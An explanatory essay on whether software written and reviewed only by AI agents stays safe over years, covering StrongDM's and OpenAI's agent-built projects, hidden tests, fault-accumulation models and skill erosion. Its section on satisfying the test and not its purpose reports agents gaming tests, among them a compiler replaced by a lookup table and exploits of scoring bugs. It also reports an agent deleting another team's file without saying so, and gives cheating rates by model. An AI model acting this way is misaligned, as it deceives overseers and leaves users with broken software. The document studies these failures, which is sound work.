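# Whether software written and reviewed only by AI can stay safe for years, and what happens to programmers' skills

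## The argument and the terms it uses

Software is a set of written instructions for a computer. Until recently, people wrote nearly all of it and other people checked it, but AI systems now do much of the writing and checking. A coding agent is an AI model that reads a codebase (all the source code behind a product), edits files, runs programs and tests, and repeats these steps until it judges the task done. *The massive change in how software is produced*, an explainer from the Australian research institute Gradient Institute, tracks how quickly these agents have improved on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source projects. The best models fixed about a third of the problems in mid-2024 and roughly 95% two years later.

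At some companies, AI agents now write most new code and other agents increasingly review it, so some code goes into use without anyone having read it. Engineers disagree about what happens to such software after several years of changes. Some expect faults to accumulate while programmers lose the skills to fix them or never learn them. Others expect tests, AI reviewers and quick repairs to replace human review.

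### How a change reaches users

Suppose an online shop wants its checkout page to accept discount codes. An engineer or an agent edits a separate copy of the codebase and opens a pull request, a proposed set of changes that others can inspect before it becomes part of the product. Automatic checks usually run first. Tests are small programs that run a piece of the software and check that the result is correct, for example that a 10% code reduces a £50 basket to £45. Static analysis inspects the code for suspect patterns without running it. Many teams have a pipeline that automatically starts such checks and prepares the new version for release. *AI-generated changes create review bottlenecks in software delivery* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports an industry survey in which 83.4% of respondents who use DevOps practices (ways of joining development to day-to-day operation) had such a pipeline.

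Code review is the check of a pull request by a person or AI other than its author. *Code Review*, a chapter of Google's book on its own engineering, describes a strict version in which essentially every change is reviewed before it enters the codebase. At least one reviewer must mark the change "LGTM", for "looks good to me". The mark means the change has passed what Google calls a correctness and comprehension check, in which another engineer confirms that the code is appropriate and does what its author claims.

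After approval, the team merges the change into the shared codebase, releases the new version and monitors it. If the discount codes break gift cards that worked the day before, the change has caused a regression. The quickest remedy is a revert, which undoes the merged change, but this works badly for a year-old change that forty others now depend on. The team can instead find the fault and write a fix, which takes longer and is itself a new pull request. In *Software Factories, Light and Dark*, the software engineer Addy Osmani (2026) draws the whole process as a closed loop in which incidents and user requests are added to the queue of work. He argues that with agents, every stage costs almost nothing except the review gate, because review depends on judgement.

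Code review does more than catch bugs. For *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review*, researchers observed, interviewed and surveyed developers and managers at Microsoft and sorted hundreds of review comments by hand. People gave finding defects as their main reason for reviewing, but the reviews were less about defects than expected. They also spread knowledge of the code, kept the team aware of changes and produced alternative solutions. Even an AI reviewer that caught every bug would not give people that knowledge or awareness.

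### Why the first version is the smaller part

Google distinguishes writing a program from maintaining it with the slogan "Software engineering is programming integrated over time." The expected lifespan of code ranges from minutes to decades, a factor of about 100,000. A script that runs once never has to work on a new operating system. Over a decade or more, most of what a program depends on is likely to change, including the language, the hardware and the libraries (ready-made code from elsewhere), and people discover security flaws in all of them.

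An example from the same book shows how a working program can contain a fault. Many programming languages offer sets, which are collections with no guaranteed order. Someone prints five fruit names from a set and writes code that relies on the order in which they appear. The tests pass. Later, a new version of the language changes the order, for speed or to block a type of attack, and the program breaks although nobody changed it. Google distinguishes code that "happens to work" from code that "is maintainable", and concedes that there is no perfect way to identify such problems. The difficulty grows with the number of users, because with enough of them, every observable behaviour of a system will have someone depending on it, even if the documentation doesn't promise it.

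Putting off change makes it harder. A team doing its first big upgrade in several years has little practice at upgrades, must make several years' worth of changes at once, and relies on assumptions that nobody has tested.

The share of a program's total cost that comes after its first release is less certain than textbooks suggest. Koskinen (2015), in a collection of published figures, puts maintenance and later development at more than 90%. George Mason University's *Overview of Software Maintenance and Evolution* also cites 90%, but allows that this may be overstated and settles on more than half. Arlene Minkiewicz, in *Lessons Learned from the ISBSG Maintenance & Support Dataset*, gives 65 to 85% as the general belief and notes that there are few studies. The Shape of Code's *Average maintenance/development cost ratio is less than one* (2017) flatly disagrees. A reader's comment there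 suggests that the figures may differ because badly designed programs are abandoned before anyone pays to maintain them.

Jina Yoon reports in *Can software factories actually work?* that at the software company PostHog, 63% of changed lines are in files that already exist, and fixes are the largest type of change, at 40%. Each of those changes is risky because, according to George Mason University, changing software "almost invariably injects new faults".

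### Degrees of human involvement

The entrepreneur Dan Shapiro proposed a scale, modelled on the levels of driving automation, for how much of the work a person hands over to AI. The programmer Simon Willison summarises it in *The Five Levels* (2026). The table adds a first row for work without AI and a column on reading.

| Level | What the person does | Does a person read the code? |
| --- | --- | --- |
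| No AI | Types every line | Yes |
| 0. "Spicy autocomplete" | Writes the program, accepting or pasting in fragments | Yes, while writing |
| 1. Coding intern | Hands over unimportant snippets | Yes, all of it |
| 2. Junior developer | Works in a pair with the model | Yes, every line |
| 3. Developer | Reviews full time while AI writes most code | Yes |
| 4. Engineering team | Works on specifications and plans; agents do the rest | The definition leaves it open |
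| 5. Dark software factory | Supplies the specification | No |

A software factory is a setup in which agents turn written specifications into running software, and it is "dark" when no person reads the code. Osmani contrasts it with a "lit" factory, where agents still do most of the building but people judge the design beforehand and read the code wherever a mistake would have serious consequences. The dispute is mainly about whether people read the code, and much less about who writes it. In their research review *Vibe Coding*, Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction, defining vibe coding as validating the result by running it without reading the code. By this definition, a program written entirely by AI is not vibe coded if its owner has read and understood it.

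AI agents now commonly write code. *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026) reports a survey by the toolmaker JetBrains, which asked more than 15,000 professional developers in May to July 2026 about their previous month's work. On average, respondents said agents wrote about 47% of their code outright, while they wrote 38% themselves with some AI help and 27% entirely by hand (the sum exceeds 100% because respondents chose ranges). About 22% said agents wrote more than 80% of their code. In the surveys behind Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), the share of respondents who used agents daily at work rose from 14% in 2025 to 37% in April 2026.

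Self-reports suggest that leaving code wholly unread is much rarer. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey in which 82% of respondents said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code, though 58% said they understand its intent but not every detail. At the start of 2026, the evidence for the dark factory was anecdotal. Shapiro knew a handful of people working that way, in teams of fewer than five. Willison visited one such team, at StrongDM, where nobody ever looked at the code and much of the agents' effort went into tests, tools and simulations of related systems. Some of the team's members had more than twenty years' experience, much of it on systems that had to be reliable.

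### The argument in steps

In *AI Has No Wisdom and Neither Will You*, the programmer Alexandru Nedelcu (2026) writes that within a month he had heard people say that code reviews are dead and that nobody reads code any more. He answers that bad code takes time to recognise. A change in one place breaks something far away, or a new feature needs edits in many places and the author forgets one. These problems take months or years to appear, but reinforcement learning, which trains a model by scoring what it tries, needs the score at once. He argues that no one can therefore train a model on maintainability, and that if a good measure of it existed, programmers would already have built it into their static analysis tools.

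Nedelcu argues that experienced engineers can often notice problems early because they have spent long hours fixing their own mistakes. In his view, people who leave writing and reading code to AI make none of the choices themselves and learn nothing from the errors, and the AI does not learn from them either. He uses language models every day and is glad to have them. His essay is based on experience and includes no measurements.

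Put together with related points from Osmani, the argument has five steps.

1. Coding agents make some faults that pass every check on the day and stay in the code. Some are plain errors. Others are technical debt, shortcuts that make later changes slower or riskier.
2. Later changes build on those faults, which makes the old ones harder to remove and new ones more likely.
3. AI reviewers miss what AI writers miss, because both learned from similar material in similar ways.
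4. People stop reading. Comprehension debt grows, meaning the gap between how much code a team runs and how much of it anyone on the team understands. Skill erosion follows: engineers lose the general ability to write and debug code, or never acquire it.
5. The system fails in a way that agents cannot repair, and no person can repair it either.

The conclusion depends on both the first three steps, which concern code, and the fourth, which concerns people. If faults accumulate but engineers keep their skills, they can fix the code at some expense. The loss of those skills seldom matters if agents keep the code sound. The last step also includes the condition that the agents themselves fail, since a system that no human understands can still be repaired if some available model is able to do it.

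Dex Horthy, co-founder of HumanLayer, reportedly ran a fully automated factory for about four months in which nobody looked at the code. According to Osmani, the result was a major failure that took painstaking manual debugging to pinpoint. This fits the claim that faults build up unseen. It is weaker evidence for the final step of the argument, because a person did track the problem down, using skills he had before the experiment began.

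The claim about training is also open to doubt. Bad design takes years to show when people make the changes, because they make them slowly. Agents could make hundreds of successive changes to a program in days, and a model developer could score the early design by how well the later changes went. Feedback on a design therefore need not take years, though it is uncertain whether this method would reproduce the surprises of real use.

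### The replies

Human review has never caught defects reliably. Reviewers skim large changes, and the Microsoft researchers found that reviews discussed defects less than people expected. AI review should therefore be compared with the review that busy people actually do. This is a good answer to the concern about bugs, but it doesn't address the fourth step, because even someone who reviews code poorly learns roughly how the system works.

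Models also keep improving. Their scores on SWE-bench Verified rose from a third to 95% in two years, and a later model might find and remove faults that an earlier one left. But the benchmark consists of single, clearly described repairs, and it doesn't measure how easy the repaired code will be to change next year. Michels and colleagues found that researchers and companies have rarely re-tested claims about AI coding after enough time had passed. They conjecture that productivity gains are real on new code but shrink or reverse on mature code, though none of the studies they collected was designed to test this.

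A third reply is that people can check software without reading its code. Programmers already trust the machine code that a compiler makes from their source code, and almost none of them look at it. StrongDM's team treats source code the same way and concentrates on showing that the product works. The comparison is limited because a compiler translates from a language with exact rules, while an agent starts from an English description that may leave out half the cases. Osmani accepts unread code where the check is easy to run, frequent and hard to fake, but wants people to read the code where a wrong answer would do serious harm and only a person would catch it.

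Finally, much code does not live long enough for any of this to matter, as Google grants for many mobile apps and early start-ups.

### Three meanings of "safe"

People on both sides use "safe" in different senses. It can mean that software does what its makers intended, that it resists attack, or that it remains open to change. Google calls this last quality sustainability, meaning that the owners can react to any valuable change that arises throughout the software's life.

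A program can have one of these properties without the others. The program that relied on the order of a set did what its author intended until something changed. A login page can pass every test that it admits rightful users, yet also admit an attacker who types something no test tried. Gradient Institute cites a 2025 analysis by the security company Veracode, in which about 45% of code samples from more than a hundred models contained a vulnerability, and the rate had not fallen as the models got better at producing working code. Veracode sells remedies for the problem and the models are now old, so the figure is a poor guide to current agents. The analysis still shows why security has to be measured separately from correctness, even when correctness scores are rising.

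Each step of the argument needs different evidence. The most direct way to test whether faults last and build up is to have agents make a long series of changes to one codebase and grade every stage with hidden tests, which the agent writing the code cannot see. A rising rate of regressions or a rising cost per change would support the argument, and it would count against the argument if both stayed flat. Records from real projects can also help, if they are used to compare how often teams revert or repair AI-written changes and human-written changes of similar difficulty.

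The value of AI review depends mainly on how much the reviewer's errors overlap with the writer's. Suppose an agent puts a fault into 10 of every 100 changes, and an AI reviewer catches four in five faults overall. Two faulty changes get through if the reviewer's misses are unrelated to the writer's, but all ten get through if the reviewer misses every fault the writer misses. Experiments can measure the overlap by giving the same faulty code to the model that wrote it, to a different model and to people.

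To test claims about skill, researchers need trials in which some people work with AI and others work without it, and then everyone takes a test unaided. To test the last step of the argument, they would have to break a system that agents built and time engineers as they try to fix it, with and without agents. They would also need to repeat this with an unfamiliar system that people wrote, since engineers have always had to repair code whose authors had left.

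## What takes the place of human reading

Two teams have published detailed accounts of making software that people neither write nor have to review. One is at StrongDM, whose products control which employees can use which computer systems, and the other is at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and a coding agent called Codex. Both teams gave up human reading as the main check on a change, but they replaced it in quite different ways.

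### StrongDM's software factory

Justin McCarthy, StrongDM's chief technology officer, started the team with two colleagues in July 2025. In *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, McCarthy (2026) says the team's two rules are that people must not write code and must not review it. He traces the idea to a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 model from October 2024. Before then, he writes, errors piled up when an agent kept working on the same program, until the program collapsed. He says that with the new model, long runs of work began to improve programs. This contradicts the claim that faults accumulate, but McCarthy offers no measurements.

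The agents did not get far until the team gave them tests to pass, and then they took shortcuts. Suppose a test checks whether a manager can open a payroll file, and the correct answer is "true". A function containing only the line `return true` would pass, but it would also let everyone else open the file. If the tests are stored beside the code, an agent can also rewrite them to match whatever the code does.

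McCarthy's team therefore uses scenarios, which describe what a user does from start to finish. It often keeps them outside the codebase, where the agents writing the code can't see them. A scenario might follow a new employee who asks for access to a finance folder, gets it once a manager approves, and loses it when they leave the company. Much of the team's software contains AI and can behave differently from one run to the next, so a language model judges the runs. The team measures "satisfaction", the share of all runs that would probably satisfy the user. If the judge accepts 970 of 1,000 runs, satisfaction is 97%.

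A single percentage does not show how serious the failures are. The software may be ready to ship if the failures in the other 30 runs are misspelt notifications, but it is nowhere near ready if they include a dismissed employee still being able to open the finance folder.

StrongDM's software has to work with other companies' services, so the team had agents build imitations of Okta (which manages logins), Jira, Slack, Google Docs, Google Drive and Google Sheets. McCarthy calls the collection the Digital Twin Universe. The team can run thousands of scenarios an hour against it without paying fees or hitting usage limits, and can test failures that would be dangerous to try on the live services. Willison (2026) reports in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software* that the agents worked from each service's public documentation and aimed for full compatibility with the popular code libraries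 that customers use to connect to it.

That is a clever target because those libraries already work with the real service. But an agent could still misread a rarely used part of Okta's documentation in the same way twice, once when building the imitation and once when building the product. The product would then work with the imitation but fail with the real Okta.

The imitations impressed Willison more than anything else he saw when he visited in October 2025. The three-month-old team already had half a dozen of them working. He compares the hidden scenarios to an outside testing department, which is expensive but very effective. McCarthy's rule of thumb is that a team has room for improvement if it spends less than $1,000 a day per engineer on tokens, the units of text by which AI companies charge. Willison puts this at about $20,000 a month per engineer and says the method interests him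 far less at that price, particularly as a competitor's agents might copy a new feature in hours.

### OpenAI's million lines

*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an internal OpenAI product that began as an empty repository in late August 2025. Ryan Lopopolo, who led the work, allowed no handwritten code. Five months later the repository held about a million lines, including tests, documentation and internal tools, and the team had merged roughly 1,500 pull requests. Hundreds of OpenAI employees had used the product. Lopopolo estimates that the work took a tenth of the time it would have taken by hand. In a later interview, Latent Space's *Extreme Harness Engineering for Token Billionaires*, he says that for the first month and a half he was ten times slower than he would have been alone.

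The "harness" in the title is everything around the agent: its tools, instructions and the automatic rules that constrain it. An engineer describes a task in words, and Codex writes the change, reviews it, gets reviews from other agents and revises until they approve it. Codex can also start the app, reproduce a reported bug, and record one video of the failure and another of the fix.

Automated tools enforce the code's design. Each part of the product is divided into layers in a fixed order, from basic data definitions to the screens users see, and code in one layer may depend only on the layers before it. Linters, a kind of static analysis tool, reject any change that breaks this rule and also enforce naming rules and file size limits. Codex wrote the linters too. Their error messages include repair instructions, so an agent that breaks a rule immediately sees how to fix the problem. Lopopolo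 says that teams normally put off such a strict design until they have hundreds of engineers, but that agents need it early.

The rules were not enough to keep the code tidy. Codex copies whatever patterns it finds in the repository, including poor ones, and the team was soon spending every Friday cleaning up what it called "AI slop". The team then wrote down its preferences as "golden principles" and set background agents to look for violations, grade each part of the code and open pull requests with repairs. A person can review most of these in under a minute. The team handles incidents in a similar way. When a missing timeout (a limit on how long a program waits for a reply) set off an alarm, Lopopolo had Codex add one and write a rule that every network call must have one.

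Lopopolo wrote in his February 2026 post that people could review pull requests but did not have to. By the time of the Latent Space interview, most human review happened after merging. Lopopolo compares himself to the technical lead of 500 people, who reads a sample of the code to learn where the teams are struggling. The "0% human review" in the interview's headline is an overstatement. Some changes still go to a person for a quick yes or no, and the team throws away rejected work and starts again. A person also creates each release and, before users get it, approves a smoke test, a short trial of the app's main functions.

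The AI reviewers are lenient by design. At first the agent writing the code accepted every comment and some pull requests never finished, so the team told reviewers to lean towards merging and to leave out minor problems. The team also let the writing agent postpone or dispute comments. Tests that seem to fail at random are often rerun instead of blocking the change. Lopopolo writes that for his team "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive," but that this approach would be irresponsible for a team producing few changes.

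Lopopolo admits he now knows little about the code. A colleague once replaced the tool that Codex used to control the app, and Lopopolo kept working without noticing. The team meets for 45 minutes every day, largely to share what has happened to the product.

### How fast the OpenAI team worked

The published figures for the team's speed conflict. Lopopolo's post gives an average of 3.5 pull requests per engineer per day. In the Latent Space interview, he gives the same rate for the end of December 2025 and 5 to 10 a day after a new model arrived in January. But Tessl's *OpenAI's Framework for Shipping Code at 70 PRs/Week* (2026), which summarises a June conversation with him, gives a rise from 3.5 to 70 per engineer per week.

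The totals support the daily figure. Five months is about 22 weeks. Even if all seven members of the later team had been there from the start, at 3.5 pull requests a week each they would have produced only about 540, far fewer than 1,500. If Tessl's starting figure should have been 3.5 a day, or 17.5 a week, the rise to 70 is fourfold, not twentyfold.

Even at the lower rates, careful reading would be hard. A million lines over 1,500 pull requests is about 670 lines each, so an engineer merging 3.5 a day would have had to read more than 2,300 lines daily.

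### Tests that the agent can see

Ordinary tests are good at catching regressions. If an agent breaks a feature that has a test, it finds out within minutes and can repair the damage before anyone is affected. But tests cover only the cases someone wrote down, and software mostly fails in combinations of cases.

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measured how much this matters for agents. They set 30 large programming tasks, ranging from a reader for a common data format (about 1,500 lines) to an operating system kernel (about 110,000). The agent received a written specification and a set of visible tests, each of which checked one feature. The researchers kept back a second set, which combined the same features as a real user would and required nothing that the specification had not already asked for. They then subtracted one pass rate from the other:

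gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

Nearly every agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but scores on the hidden tests varied widely. On a database task, agents often wrote separate code for joining two tables, grouping the rows and filtering the groups. Each piece worked alone, but when one query needed all three, the grouping code could not find the columns the join had added. One such program passed 100% of the visible tests and 35% of the hidden ones.

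Larger programs had larger gaps. Zhao and colleagues found that the 90th-percentile gap, which only the worst tenth of runs exceeded, grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size. Size explained only about a fifth of the variation, so it is a poor predictor of the gap in any one program. Stronger models had smaller gaps, though never zero. The main agents ran on GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, which newer models have overtaken, so today's gaps are probably smaller. Good and bad programs scored about the same on the visible tests, so those tests gave almost no indication of the gap.

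### Satisfying the test and not the purpose

An agent asked to build a compiler instead ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the correct outputs in a 2,900-line table, and wrote a program that looked them up. This program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had produced a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The system around the agent automatically kept the version that scored higher on the visible tests, which was the lookup table.

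Researchers call this reward hacking, which means the agent gets the score without doing the work the score is supposed to measure. Most cases are less blatant. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) documents an agent repairing a date-handling library. The agent noted that the visible tests used the default settings and expected a particular kind of arithmetic, and it added a code branch that checks for those settings. The tests pass, but a user with other settings may get a wrong date.

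Models sometimes cheat even when they understand what users want. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (METR, 2025) reports that models exploited bugs in METR's scoring code despite knowing that users would not want this, and disowned the strategy when asked. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (MIRI, 2026) quotes an OpenAI model in training that wrote "This hack can satisfy the test" in its reasoning as it considered reading the answer from the test.

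How often current agents cheat depends heavily on the model. Gray Swan, a security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, which includes a test of how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 simulated settings, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching the goal in a way that defeats its point, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one scenario, an agent had to free space in a storage area that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. A Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), adds results for more models.

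| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% | Gray Swan |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% | Gray Swan |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% | InternetUA |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% | InternetUA |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% | Gray Swan |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% | Gray Swan |
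| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% | InternetUA |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% | Faisal |

A company can't use these rates to forecast cheating in its own code, because Gray Swan's scenarios are not a sample of anyone's daily work. The spread between models matters more, because a team that switches to a cheaper model may get many times as much cheating and won't see the difference in its visible tests.

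An AI agent's surroundings also affect whether it cheats. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six leading models. When agents learned that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. The habit carried over to a new problem with no teammates' work to copy, where the cheating rate was 70% among agents that had earlier seen a cheat accepted and 32% among those that had not.

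This is a concern for a software factory because every agent that works on a codebase sees what earlier agents left there. Lopopolo's team had already noticed that Codex copies bad patterns along with good ones. A merged cheat could serve as an example for later agents, although Vaid tested shared records of submissions, not codebases that grow over months.

Evidence from everyday use is weaker. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* has collected 3,607 public complaints about misbehaving agents. An AI classifier labelled 217 of them as reward hacking and 45 as tampering with tests. Nobody has verified the complaints or counted the tasks that went well, so they show that people report such behaviour outside the laboratory but not how common it is.

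### Tests that the agent cannot see

Hidden tests catch the crudest cheating, as the lookup-table compiler shows, but they also catch honest mistakes. *Countdown-Code* (2026) warns that when a program passes visible tests and fails hidden ones, the agent may have made a mistake rather than cheated. Zhao and colleagues call the whole difference between visible and hidden test results a "reward hacking gap", but when they inspected programs by hand, they found that deliberate exploits were rare and that most failures came from features that didn't work together. Either way, the software's owner is left with a broken program that passes every visible test.

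Showing the agent more and better tests did not reliably close the gap. Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, some of them about as hard as the hidden ones. On one database task the gap fell from 35 points to 9, but on the compiler task it grew by 25 points, as the agent struggled to meet many conflicting demands in closely connected code. On several other tasks it hardly changed.

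Hidden tests can also share the blind spots of the people who write them. Claude's C Compiler, a 186,000-line program that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision, passes every test in a well-known suite of more than 900 programs. It passed only 83.3% of the hidden tests written by Zhao and colleagues. In nearly all the failures, it accepted a program that it should have rejected, such as one that gives three numbers to a function that takes two. The well-known suite contains only correct programs, so neither the agent nor its supervisors had found the problem. The new tests caught it because the researchers had thought to include 61 faulty programs. Without those, the compiler would have passed nearly all the hidden tests.

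A hidden test also becomes less hidden each time an agent learns its result. McCarthy writes that scenarios "drive" StrongDM's agents towards a working program, so some information about failures must reach them. An agent that is told twenty times that the finance-folder scenario has failed can adjust the code until it passes, as it could with a visible test. *SpecBench* includes an earlier experiment that suggests repetition is itself risky. When agents worked to improve a visible score, the share of tasks where the score rose with no real improvement grew from 26% after 10 steps to 58% after 100. A team can hold back some scenarios until just before release and never use them to guide the work, but it then has to keep writing new ones.

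Agents sometimes find answers outside the test as well. NIST, the US standards agency, calls this solution contamination and has found it on SWE-bench Verified. The real fixes for that benchmark's problems are public, so an agent with internet access may be able to look them up. A company that hides its scenarios in a separate folder has to make sure no agent can open the folder, search for a copy or read an old log of the results.

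### Static analysis

Static analysis applies the same rules to every line of every change. It suits rules about form. A linter can verify that no screen reads directly from the database, that no file exceeds a set length, or that every network call has a timeout. Human reviewers check such things inconsistently, and the OpenAI team's rules probably enforce them better than human reading would.

The rules miss faults that depend on what the software is for. A checkout function that takes 10% off twice can still pass checks on naming, file length and dependency order. People also tend to write rules after something has gone wrong. The OpenAI team wrote its timeout rule because a timeout was missing, and there will be other faults that no rule covers yet.

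In *Harness Engineering*, Birgitta Böckeler (2026), an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, made a similar criticism of the OpenAI project as a whole. She noted that all its measures aim at keeping the code orderly and easy to change, and she found no explanation of how the team verifies that the product does what it should. That is a little harsh, since Lopopolo describes agents that operate the app and film their repairs. But those agents are checking their own work, and his post describes nothing like StrongDM's separate, hidden scenarios. Böckeler also doubted that teams could easily apply such rules to older software. She compared it to running an analysis tool on a codebase that has never had one and being overwhelmed by alerts.

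### Staged release and rollback

A team can limit the harm a fault does instead of trying to find every fault in advance. In a staged release, the team gives a new version to a small share of users and watches for errors, slow pages or a fall in completed orders. If something looks wrong, the team rolls back, returning everyone to the previous version. A staged release catches faults that tests missed, because users do things that no tester thought of.

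Releasing a new version to a few customers first catches faults that are frequent and visible. Suppose a shop takes 100,000 orders a day and gives the new version to 1% of its customers for a day, then to everyone. The first group places about 1,000 orders. A fault that breaks half of them will show up within minutes, but one that affects one order in 5,000 has an 82% chance of not occurring at all that day. Other faults never raise an error. For example, a page that shows customers each other's addresses can still load quickly and complete orders, so the team may learn of the fault from someone outside the company, such as a journalist.

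Rolling back restores the old code but does not recall leaked addresses or emails already sent. Any wrong prices that the new version wrote to the database also remain there for the old version to read.

The OpenAI team could rely on easy corrections partly because its product is a desktop app, mostly for colleagues. When the Latent Space hosts asked whether it was infrastructure that must almost never fail, Lopopolo said it was not. StrongDM's team builds software that controls who can access what, so a mistake may do its damage before anyone thinks of rolling back. McCarthy's account doesn't mention staged release.

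### Formal proof

A formal proof covers all inputs, while tests try only some, so a proof can rule out whole classes of faults that tests would find only by luck. An engineer or an agent writes the specification as an exact mathematical statement and then constructs a proof that the code satisfies it. A small program called a proof checker verifies each step. Reward hacking of the `return true` kind does not work on a sound checker, because there is no list of test cases to memorise.

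But the proof connects the code to the specification and says nothing about whether the specification is right. Take the shop that wants a code for 10% off. Someone writes this specification, where p is the price of the basket in pounds and d is the number on the discount code:

for every p ≥ 0 and every d from 0 to 100, total(p, d) = max(0, p − d)

Code can be proved to match its specification and still be wrong, because the specification itself can be wrong. Suppose a shop wants a discount to take 10% off the price, but the specification says to take off £10. An agent writes a function that subtracts the discount from the price and returns zero if the result is negative. The proof is short, and the checker accepts it. A customer with a £100 basket pays £90, as intended, but one with a £50 basket pays £40 instead of £45, and one with an £8 basket pays nothing. A test on a £100 basket would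 have missed the error, but anyone who knew the discount was meant to be a percentage and tried a £50 basket would have found it.

A specification can also be true but too weak. If it requires only that the total is never negative and never more than the original price, a function that always returns zero satisfies it, even though everything in the shop is then free. An agent free to write both the code and the specification could produce something like this, for the same reason that agents write `return true`.

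Someone who knows what the software is for therefore still has to read the specification, which often takes much less time than reading the code. Formal proof suits properties that are easy to state and damaging to violate, such as "no customer can read another customer's orders". It helps little with a requirement such as "the checkout page is easy to use", which nobody knows how to write as mathematics. The proof also assumes that everything around the code behaves as described, including the other companies' services that StrongDM had to imitate. Neither McCarthy nor Lopopolo reports using formal proof.

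### Responsibility and the length of the record

Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* accepts that agent-written code may turn out better than human code, and praises the imitated services as proof that the economics of software have changed. The main technical concern it raises is that StrongDM uses AI to judge what AI has built, so the builder and the judge may overlook the same faults. The essay somewhat overstates the absence of people when it says that no human wrote the tests, because it also says that StrongDM's engineers curate the scenarios, which involves their judgement about what a customer needs.

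The essay's legal points are harder to answer. If an access-control product fails because of an error that no person ever saw, it is unclear whether to blame the engineers who designed the factory, the company that supplied the model or the company that sold the product. A vendor could truthfully tell customers that agents wrote the code, that other agents tested it and that satisfaction exceeded a threshold. Customers could not judge this claim, because no standard defines a sufficient satisfaction score and no audit method covers software made this way. Contracts still use disclaimers written for software that people built and reviewed. The essay suggests that a confident vendor might one day offer a warranty based on its scenarios and scores, but notes that insurers have no model for pricing one.

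Both teams' records are short, and both come from the people who did the work. StrongDM's team had existed for less than seven months when McCarthy published his account. Lopopolo's post covers five months on a product built from scratch, and Böckeler points out that OpenAI has an interest in persuading people that AI can maintain code. Neither man reports how many defects reached users, how many changes the team had to revert, or whether changes became slower or more expensive as the codebase grew. Lopopolo acknowledges the largest gap, which is that his team does not yet know whether the design of a system written entirely by agents will stay coherent over years.

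## How faults accumulate when agents build on their own code

Every large codebase contains faults, and a team can tolerate a stable number of them. The argument against unread code holds only if that number grows. Its growth depends on how often changes add faults, how quickly the team repairs them, and how much old faults contribute to new ones.

### A simple model

A short calculation shows how these rates combine. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers. Let D be the number of faults in a codebase at the start of a week. The number a week later is

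D(next) = (1 − r)·D + c·(p + k·D)

Here c is the number of changes per week, and p is the chance that a change adds a lasting fault when the code has none. The team repairs a share r of its faults each week. Each existing fault adds k to the chance that a new change introduces another, because later code relies on the faulty code. For example, if a function sometimes returns a price in pence instead of pounds, an agent adding gift cards may copy the mistake.

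If k·c is smaller than r, the stock of faults settles at

D = c·p / (r − k·c)

Suppose a team makes 100 changes a week (c = 100) and repairs 10% of the existing faults each week (r = 0.1). Each change has a 2% chance of adding a fault (p = 0.02), plus 0.05 percentage points for every fault already in the code (k = 0.0005). The number of faults settles at c·p / (r − k·c) = 2 / 0.05 = 40. At that level each change has a 4% chance of adding a fault, so the team adds an average of four a week and repairs four.

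Suppose the team uses agents to make 200 changes a week and everything else stays the same. Then k·c rises to 0.1, the same as r, and the stock of faults never settles. It grows by 4 a week, from 40 to almost 250 after a year. If the team makes 250 changes a week instead, the growth accelerates and the stock passes 650 within the year.

Better code alone does not solve the problem, because even if the agents halve p, the stock of faults at 200 changes a week still grows by 2 a week. If the team instead repairs 20% of its faults each week, the stock stays at 40. In this model, a team that doubles its output can keep its stock of faults steady by also doubling the share it repairs.

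The formula is too simple for forecasting, because faults differ in severity and teams slow down when things break, but it shows which quantities matter. An experiment can estimate k by testing whether agents do worse on code that already contains their own mistakes, and can record how often they repair those mistakes.

### The same task on two versions of the code

Later tasks may simply be harder than earlier ones, so Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, gave agents each later task twice. Their October 2026 benchmark, SWE-Maintain, contains 100 episodes from the histories of 50 real Python projects. Each episode consists of three successive changes, such as a bug fix followed by two new features. For the second and third changes, an agent worked once from code containing the original developers' earlier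 changes and once from code containing its own. The task, the model and the hidden tests were the same both times.

The researchers also replayed the developers' changes in order and confirmed that earlier tests kept passing, excluding tests that a later change had deliberately made obsolete. So if an earlier test failed on the agent's version, the agent's code had caused the failure.

Five coding systems, each running on GPT-5.6 Luna and on DeepSeek V4 Flash, produced 1,996 pairs of results. Neither model is among the strongest of late 2026. Agents solved 5.6 percentage points fewer of the new tasks when they built on their own work, and all ten combinations of system and model did worse. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance. On the first change, where both runs started from identical code, the runs that would later build on their own work did 1.8 points better. They then fell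 behind by 4.0 points at the second change and 7.2 at the third.

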